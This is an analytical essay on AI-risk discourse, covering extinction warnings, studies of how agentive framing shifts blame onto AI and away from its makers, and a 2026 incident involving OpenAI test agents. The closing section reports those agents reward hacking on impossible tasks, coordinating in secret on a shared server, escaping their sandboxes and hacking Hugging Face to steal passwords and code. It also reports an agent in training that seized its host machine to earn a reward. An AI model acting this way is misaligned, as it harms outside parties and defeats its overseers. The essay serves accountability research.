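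None of this rules out self-interest among the executives. Altman and Hassabis gave up almost nothing by signing one sentence, and they may have hoped it would make their companies look both powerful and responsible. They may also have believed the warning and thought it better for a careful company to build such AI before a careless one did. The warning could help sales whether or not they believed it, so the advertising explanation fits either case. But it doesn't explain the warning's origin well, since Norbert Wiener and Nick Bostrom had described machines with unintended aims long before there was an AI product to advertise.

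The word "hype" also implies that the systems are weak. Bender, for example, has called a language model a "synthetic text extruding machine". Bender and Hanna finished writing *The AI Con* (2025) in late 2024, but a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that the book's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and predicting this was not an exaggeration just because it flattered the people building them. Whether a more capable system would also escape control is a separate question.

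### Deference and weak rules

The second explanation is political. In the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were mostly discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril argues that by warning of future catastrophe, executives could make those problems look small and present themselves as the only people able to control what they had made. He notes that none of the executives who had asked for a pause kept to one. Musk, for example, announced a new AI company that July.

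Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in September 2023. She repeated the sentence about extinction, a danger missing from official lists of AI risks a few years earlier, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks the executives kept telling the story because they saw how well it worked, not because they had planned this in a secret meeting.

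The speech shows that a warning signed by company heads reached the top of the Commission within four months, but it shows much less about how the warning affected the law. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still regulates the use of AI in hiring and requires people to label deepfakes. It also puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, partly because of fears of extreme risks. The Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning of extinction, to chair a working group on the code of practice for these models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three scholars of technology who are critical of such fears, treat his appointment as a sign that the fears have political influence. If they are right, some of that influence has created extra work for the companies.

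AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin organisation that published Kayser-Bril's article, also published a more theoretical version of the argument. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, says that distant risks don't threaten a company's profits, because if AI stays controllable the profits are safe, and if it doesn't, everybody is dead and profits no longer matter. This leaves out the possibility that a government believes the warning and acts on it while the company is still making money.

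In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models, set up an oversight board and made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. As Bareis and colleagues note, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to draft the bill. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told the governor that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

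Supporters of the deference explanation can say that Altman risked little by signing and that OpenAI showed its real preference when a law was proposed. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but anyone who makes it concedes that the warning led to a proposed law the company didn't want, and that the people who took the warning most seriously supported that law.

Newsom objected that the bill applied to large models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. A critic who wants attention on present uses could have made much the same argument. In this case, that argument helped companies that were trying to avoid liability for what AI might do later.

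Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the deference explanation better. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators of AI models would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose officials suspected that a model would help people make a biological weapon, but needed two more months of tests to be sure. Under this rule, the company could release the model in the meantime, because suspicion alone would not show that the risk was imminent.

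The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that warns of catastrophe had drafted rules under which the company itself would be hard to stop. Congress may have been more willing to listen to Anthropic because of its reputation for taking the danger seriously, which is roughly what Kayser-Bril would predict.

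However, the draft's critics were safety advocates, who called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They shared the company's stated fear and judged the draft against it. A legislator who had never heard of catastrophic risk would have had less reason to object to the word "imminent".

Others who share the fear want much harsher rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. As Reason described it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and a bill that fails costs a company little. Still, it would be hard to call it deferential. (A later section takes up the SAFE AI Act,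 a draft that deals with developers' liability.)

Promises have probably done as much as warnings to win companies lenient treatment. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) links AGI to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House had just passed. It describes promises that AGI will cure diseases and solve the climate crisis, and state laws can look like an obstacle to those goals. The fear that AI might kill everyone gives no obvious reason to stop states from regulating it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025.

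### Distraction from present harms

The third explanation is the most common. When the extinction statement came out, Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) complained that the statement distracted people from demonstrable risks such as propaganda and bias. *Nature*'s editors asked everyone to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, extended the complaint to the idea of AGI itself in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

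*The AI Con* opens with a forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. He began by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna contrast this with Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a face-matching program had wrongly linked his driving-licence photograph to a theft. Police there later held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Bender and Hanna think talking about p(doom) lets powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while they ignore people like Williams and Woodruff.

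*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk draw people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

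Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject matter would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

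As one would expect, the existential headlines increased fears of catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and the third study. If concern were a fixed quantity, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once.

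| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

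Only one of the seven numbers is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower out of ten, as the distraction explanation predicts. That result just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. The clearest result is the opposite effect in the first study, where reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Every group in the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

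The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It uses "complements" to mean that one worry about AI tends to strengthen the others. This is plausible, because a reader who learns that a company cannot control its product may also trust the company less about bias. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

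Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a senator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The first two studies did ask participants to rank risks and offered them a petition to sign, which is a little closer to choosing, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings. Participants also answered after reading five headlines once, so the results don't show what effect two years of such headlines would have, or how they affect editors and legislators.

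Other research suggests that the public is hard to distract in this way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement with AI policy, tested messages about it and found that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Even a campaigner who cares only about extinction would therefore do well to talk about jobs. But this argument also gives the other side some support, since warnings of extinction would suit a company that wanted the public to worry without acting.

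Whether extinction warnings distract lawmakers is harder to study. Schumer asked about p(doom) in the eighth of nine forums, which was about long-term risks. Earlier forums had covered jobs, elections, and privacy and liability. The anecdote shows that extinction got a place on the Senate's agenda, and perhaps more than its share of the publicity. To show that it distracted lawmakers, someone would have to establish that they would otherwise have used the eighth forum to discuss existing harms, such as wrongful arrests.

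The same difficulty arises with money. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship it ran had placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who led the forums. People who work on discrimination may well envy that influence. But the foundation's other main interest was global health, so without the fear of extinction it might have spent the money on malaria rather than on biased software.

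Defenders of the warnings also argue that present harms did not lose attention or resources as talk of extinction spread widely after 2023. This is the right kind of evidence, since it concerns how people actually behaved over months or years. But ChatGPT had just made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so attention to bias could have risen after 2023 and still have been lower than it would have been without the warnings. A comparison of before and after cannot rule that out.

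Müller and Spielkamp have a better argument about followers of longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate today's decisions. They accept that work on present risks and work on distant risks could in principle support each other, but they think this is impossible for longtermists. Suppose a foundation can either save a million people for certain or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If it counts only the eight billion people alive today, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average, so it chooses the first. If it also counts ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the second option saves ten billion lives on average. With numbers this large, preventing almost any present harm would rank below slightly reducing the risk of extinction.

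For a foundation that reasons this way, the two kinds of work do compete. But for most people who worry about extinction, the concern doesn't depend on the figure of ten thousand trillion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, relies on the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An engineer can apply this principle to a dam without counting unborn generations, and still find time to repair a leaking pipe.

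There is better evidence for a narrower kind of distraction, in which writers focus on AI catastrophe but overlook the people who would bring it about. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases for papers on existential risk from AI and ended up with 81. Almost none discussed economic, institutional or material conditions, such as who pays for AI and who controls the chips and data centres. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who had complained of this same oversight, wrote one of the few sceptical papers in the set.

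The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English that two databases had indexed by September 2024, so it misses much of the debate, which takes place in books, blogs and company reports. The reviewers also openly dislike the idea of existential risk. Even so, the omission they describe is large, and the topic does not require it. Bareis and colleagues point to one paper that directly addressed the interests and power of the big technology companies and compared runaway AI to the corporations themselves.

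## Does calling an AI an agent make people blame its makers less?

Readers may still blame companies for what AI does, even when a paper hardly mentions those companies. Critics of the agency framing, including Timnit Gebru's group and Brookings, usually assume that readers who see the machine as an agent will expect less of the people behind it, an assumption psychologists have tested.

The critics are right only if readers blame the machine more and its makers less. Experiments support the first part fairly well. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, for example, describes an earlier study in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. There is much weaker support for the claim that people blame the makers less, which the objection depends on.

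### She toppled the candle

The experiments on AI build on older ones about accidents. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs. Smith, whose napkin catches fire as she leaves a restaurant. About half read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". The others read that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated her blame at 4.83 and the second at 4.01. The fire cost the restaurant $1,500, of which the first group thought she should pay $935 and the second $689.

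In another experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 students how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. Students who read "she toppled the candle" still charged her $153 more, so the wording affected the penalty even when the panel had already decided how much she was to blame.

They then asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. The participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39% from those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" and 30% from those who read that "part of the bodice tore". The difference appeared even among people who watched the video. Almost all of Timberlake's extra blame came out of the share given to chance, and Jackson's share stayed at about 27%.

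Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the restaurant candle experiments in English with a large American sample and got the same result. Croatian students, reading in their own language, showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine.

Outside the laboratory, blame can also influence wording. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched someone cause damage and described it in their own words. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to use phrases like "she toppled it". A journalist who writes "the chatbot lied" may therefore have blamed the chatbot before choosing the verb.

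These experiments also don't test whether people blame someone less when there is something else to blame, which matters for AI. The candle stories differ in whether a sentence presents Mrs. Smith as doing something, and nobody who reads "the candle toppled" blames the candle. But people who read "the chatbot recommended a dangerous cure" might blame the chatbot. They might then blame the company less, or they might blame the chatbot in addition to the company.

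### The "Dr. A.I." story

Petersen and Almor (2025) tested this directly in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot from a company called Health A.I. The chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company designed Dr. A.I. to give advice based on the company's data, and a recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I."

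Petersen and Almor dropped students who did not finish or could not recall the story, which left 57 in the agent group and 65 in the instrument group. Each student rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and their own experience with AI.

Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent version made people hold the company less responsible. In their statistical model, chance alone would produce an effect that large about 4% of the time. But the company's plain average score was slightly higher among people who read the agent version (72.1) than among those who read the instrument version (69.3). The AI's averages were 49.9 and 49.1, respectively.

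Petersen and Almor warn that these averages are not very informative because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. That is a fair reason to use a statistical model suited to such ratings. However, the median rating for the company was also about the same in both groups, at 72 and 71.

The model shows an effect because it includes an interaction term, which lets the effect of the wording vary with a student's experience of AI. Suppose the agent version lowered the company's rating by 10 points among students who use AI every day and raised it by 10 among an equal number who never do. The average effect would be zero. A model with an interaction term would still give a figure for the wording, but that figure would usually be the effect on a student at the zero point of the experience scale, not on students in general.

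An effect that appears only this way is weak evidence, partly because measuring how an effect varies takes far more people than measuring the effect itself. A quarter of this sample is about 30 students, or roughly 15 for each version of the story. Petersen and Almor had also predicted that the wording would influence inexperienced students more, but they report the reverse for judgments of the company's responsibility.

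The reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Petersen and Almor report that the agent version lowered ratings of the company's responsibility at every level of experience, and lowered them most among more experienced people. But in their model, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs. That would mean either that the drop shrank as experience grew or that the agent version raised the ratings among the least experienced.

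A small fall is still possible, because with groups of this size and ratings this scattered, the usual margin of error on the averages runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 11. Even a clear fall would not have shown that grammar caused it, since only the instrument version mentions "the company's data" and only the agent version calls the advice an error. Both versions also end with the families preparing to sue Health A.I., which gives every student a hint about whom to blame.

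### Dividing blame and rating it

How researchers ask about blame may matter more than how they describe the AI. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies of whether people who see a mind in an AI blame the company less, and the results varied with the form of the question participants were asked.

In one of them, 101 people read about a video service whose AI showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Half the stories named the AI Tony, described him as able to "make intentional decisions" and added that he was "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". The others called it only "the AI" or "the algorithm". Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties, and *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* gives these average shares:

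| Party | AI without a name | "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Team managing the AI | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The company's share fell by about six points, as the critics would expect. The drop was barely significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, and would not have been significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The programmer's share rose slightly. The combined share for the people who made and ran the AI (the company, the programmer and the management team) fell from 83% to 79%.

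In an earlier study of 163 people, Joo used separate ratings, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. In one of its stories, a university's AI gave people of high status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read that the AI was Tay, a tall man of thirty with a dog, who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants rated Tay's fault at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.4 for an AI without a personality. The company's rating rose from 5.6 to 6.0, and the programmers' rose too, though these increases could be due to chance. The margin of error for the change in the company's rating runs from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.83, so even a modest fall is unlikely.

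This difference matters to the dispute because dividing a fixed total can produce the effect that critics describe. If participants have 100 points to give out and an experimenter gets them to give the AI more, everyone else's combined share must fall, whatever the participants think of them.

Converting blame ratings into shares can make a company seem less blamed even when its rating hasn't fallen. Suppose a woman rates a company's blame at 90 out of 100 and its chatbot's at 10. She then reads an article that makes the chatbot sound cunning, and raises its blame to 40. She is as angry with the company as before and would fine it just as much, but if a researcher turns her ratings into shares, the company's share drops from 90% to 69%. Similarly, the company's average rating in Joo's vaccine study went up, but its rough share of the total would fall from 30.0% to 29.6%.

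Some decisions do involve a fixed total. An insurer that splits a bill among three firms has to reach 100%, and a short headline may have room for only one culprit. But a regulator fining a developer doesn't have to reduce the fine because the chatbot also behaved badly. A later section explains why shares of causal responsibility need not add up to one. To show that the agency framing hides people, critics need evidence that those people are blamed less even when the total isn't fixed.

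The stories and the descriptions of the AI's mind also changed between Joo's studies, so the form of the question may not have caused the difference. Joo suggests that people who rate each party separately may find it harder to tell their roles apart, and mentions an earlier study with a similar discrepancy. A better test would give everyone the same story and change only the form of the question.

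### A bank hack, with and without a developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026) used separate ratings in all five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American participants read about a widely used AI that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

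In the low-agency story, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank, which is misuse. In the medium-agency story, which resembles misalignment, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack the accounts.

In the experiment comparing these stories, about 160 people rated how much Brown and the AI were to blame. When Brown ordered the hack, he got 87 and the AI got 47. When he asked only for money, he got 50 and the AI got 74. Part of this shift is surely reasonable, because a man who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a robbery. In another version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would give it influence. The ratings hardly changed, with 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI, so people seem to have cared mostly about who chose the crime.

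None of these stories mentioned a developer, and participants did not rate one. Carro and Lagnado therefore added a negligent developer to the two main stories and tested them on another 159 people. In the misuse story, the developer released the AI to beat its competitors, even though its own tests had shown that the AI could find ways to attack banks. In the misalignment story, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked. The table gives rounded figures from both experiments.

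| Story | User: cause | User: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame | Developer: cause | Developer: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no developer | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 | – | – |
| Misuse, with developer | 86 | 88 | 54 | 49 | 78 | 78 |
| Misalignment, no developer | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 | – | – |
| Misalignment, with developer | 38 | 36 | 73 | 68 | 82 | 82 |

In the misalignment story, Brown's ratings fell by about 13 points when participants learned that the developer had been negligent. The AI's ratings fell by 5 or 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans, but not how they judge the AI. The figures only partly support this, because the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. In the misuse story, Brown's blame and causality ratings didn't fall at all, perhaps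 because the developer's negligence doesn't excuse a man who orders a robbery.

The ratings of the developer's blame are more informative. The misalignment story strongly frames the AI as an agent that "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to rob the bank. Yet participants who also learned about the missing tests blamed the developer more than the AI, by 82 to 68. Evidently, they could blame the company that built the AI without believing that the AI was a mere tool.

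Showing that agency framing has no effect on the developer's blame would take a slightly different experiment, one that kept the developer's faults the same while making the AI more or less of an agent. The two stories come close to this, and the developer got about as much blame in the one where the AI acted on its own. But in the other story the developer had seen the danger and ignored it, which many people would consider worse. The AI's independence could therefore have reduced the developer's blame without the experiment detecting it.

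Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Brown for money and he decided to hack the bank. His blame score was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. People apparently blamed a human more than a machine for the same act.

Another of their results gives the critics more support. They rewrote the misalignment story so that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The new version added no people, and participants could raise one rating without lowering another. Even so, Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28, and his rating as a cause fell by half. More detail about the machine can evidently make a person seem less important, even when the detail is technical and makes the AI sound less like a person. An engineer's accurate report might have the same effect. But Brown had done little wrong in the story,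 so the result doesn't show that a negligent company would benefit in the same way.

Carro and Lagnado think their findings count against a responsibility gap, since people still held a human responsible when the AI acted independently. The findings do show that people readily find someone to blame, but a philosopher who believes in such gaps could answer that the public is sometimes wrong, and that a developer who had tested carefully would not deserve the blame.

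### Credit for art and outrage at discrimination

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500 and announced that it was "not the product of a human mind". The French collective that had printed and sold it kept the money, and Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose published code the collective had apparently adapted, got nothing. The case led Epstein, Levine and colleagues to ask, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), whether calling the AI an artist takes credit from the people involved.

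They gave about 320 people a similar story, which described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist in its own right. Some read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction, others that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. When the AI was called an artist, participants assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist who used it. But they also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Participants likewise gave the human artist less of the award or fine and the technologist more.

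The artist resembles a user or deployer, and the technologist resembles a developer. Agency framing led people to hold the artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible, whereas critics fear that it makes people blame developers less. A plausible reason is that a machine's impressive abilities make people think of whoever gave it those abilities. However, the technologist was one person, and people may feel differently about a large company whose chatbot has hurt someone. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the two versions differed in what the AI appeared to do as well as in how it was described.

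Blame can also fall because people see the machine as having no mind. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, asked Americans about an invented technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human recruiter had scored women lower than men, and others that an algorithm had. In an experiment with 770 people, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 over the recruiter's discrimination and 61 over the algorithm's. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and this statistically accounted for the difference. Across their eight studies, Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the organisation responsible, or legally liable, when an algorithm had discriminated.

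This is an advantage for companies, but it comes from handing the decision to software, not from describing the software as a person. It resembles agency laundering, in which the software's apparent neutrality is part of the excuse. Bigman and colleagues got a different result when they varied only the description. They told some of 737 participants that the algorithm was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes, and told others that it was "a tool" that computed information. The human-like description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced, but average outrage was 52 in both groups.

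Information about the programmers made more difference. In another experiment, some participants read that the software came from a company run by men and known for treating women badly. Their outrage was 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, as high as for a human recruiter, compared with 5.5 when participants learned nothing about the programmers. Outrage was only 5.0 when the company was known for treating women well, although the algorithm had discriminated in the same way. Information about a system's makers can therefore restore people's anger, but a company with a good reputation may face less of it.

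People don't always judge someone more leniently for using AI. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with representative samples in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed a person more for producing something harmful with a language model than without one.

### What a short story cannot test

All the experiments on AI used short written stories, most of them invented, and asked participants for their opinion straight away. Most participants were students or people paid to answer questions online. They read the material only once, like the people in Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines.

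Describing an AI differently also had only small effects, where it had any, and detecting small effects requires large samples. Bigman and colleagues recruited about 800 people for their test of wording to have a good chance of detecting a small difference. Petersen and Almor had 122 students and Joo's study of Tony had 101, so either study could easily have missed or exaggerated a modest effect.

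A short story also tells its readers things that the public often doesn't know. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer after reading that it had skipped its tests, but people who read a real news report may never learn whether there were any. A reporter who has explained what the chatbot did may feel that the story is complete and leave out the developer's decisions. The agency framing could then protect the company without changing how anyone judges the facts. Carro and Lagnado didn't test this, because they asked about the developer only when participants had read about its negligence. Researchers could test it by giving one group a report that includes the developer's decisions and another group a report of the same incident that omits them, then asking both groups about the developer.

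None of these experiments used real juries or regulators. Jurors hear lawyers for both sides and argue with each other before they decide, and a regulator can demand the test records. That scrutiny might weaken the effect of a phrase like "the system decided". But Fausey and Boroditsky's participants still charged Mrs. Smith more after learning an independent panel's verdict, and still blamed Timberlake more after watching the video, so better evidence may not remove the influence of wording.

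## Who answers for the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, so this was not misuse. Over about two and a half days, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied passwords and private source code. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose software had attacked it.

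The participants in the experiments on blame read a few invented paragraphs, but this incident led to two long reports, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators, and a lawsuit. We can therefore tell the story in both framings and check what each leaves out.

### The story of the agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI system can attack software with a known flaw. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which it should be able to reach only by exploiting the flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its August technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of them.

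Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, which include the reasoning each agent wrote out along the way.

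On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of the agents given impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat. They noticed that they all installed software from the same internal server and started leaving each other notes on it. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

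Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check.

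Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, but at least one refused. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quoted that agent's judgement that the plan was malicious and wanted the agent's name published so that people could honour it.

OpenAI gives a simpler motive, saying the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". If that is right, OpenAI could prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better, but doing so would have achieved nothing if the agents already had them.

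OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, it told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way of setting the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. Such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. OpenAI had also deliberately trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

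An engineer could use this account to remove the impossible tasks, stop rewarding agents for breaking out of an exercise, and look for the same behavior in other models. But as the July events have been described so far, the only thing anyone at OpenAI did was start a test.

### The story of the company

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) starts six weeks earlier, on May 26, when an OpenAI team first saw something wrong. It counts 64 days from then to July 29, when the company found the last copy of the model still running. The table follows OpenAI's report, except for the inaction on May 26, which Nguyen and colleagues report.

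| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Took no steps to shut the work down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
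| July 5 | After a crash and another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared server | Took the server offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and, by July 6, blocked the routes they knew about |
| July 7 | – | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
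| July 19–20 | A further alert led them to stolen Hugging Face passwords | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | – | Announced the incident publicly |
| July 23–29 | One more copy from the same family of models was still running | Reported the family shut down on July 23, stopped all work on the main model on July 25 and shut down the stray copy on July 29 |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, a few days after the restart. By then OpenAI's staff had seen three signs of trouble in six weeks. The agents' reasons matter little in this account, because whatever they were, a manager could have prevented the break-in by keeping the tests switched off on July 7.

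Nguyen and colleagues say that the responders on June 27 had found a board on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Those figures are from Wijk and colleagues, who counted messages sent later, between July 8 and July 13. The mistake favours Nguyen and colleagues' case because it makes the June 27 advice look worse than the evidence shows.

Even in this version, it is hard to identify a responsible person. OpenAI writes that when it repaired the server in July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. But the responders had traced the June 27 alert to a message board more than a week earlier, so the people who made the decision were not the ones who knew. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and the sentence "OpenAI chose to resume" hides it nearly as well as "the agents escaped" does.

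OpenAI's wording makes it even harder to see who decided to restart the tests. The company writes in its report that "OpenAI deployed mitigations" and that "OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory deployment offline" (Artifactory is the shared server), but it describes the restart with "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." OpenAI is the subject of the sentences about repairs, while the tests seem to have restarted by themselves, like the candle that toppled in Fausey and Boroditsky's experiment. The sentence about the restart leaves out who made the decision, even though it mentions no rogue agent and uses no anthropomorphism.

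### Does asking why the agents did it help OpenAI?

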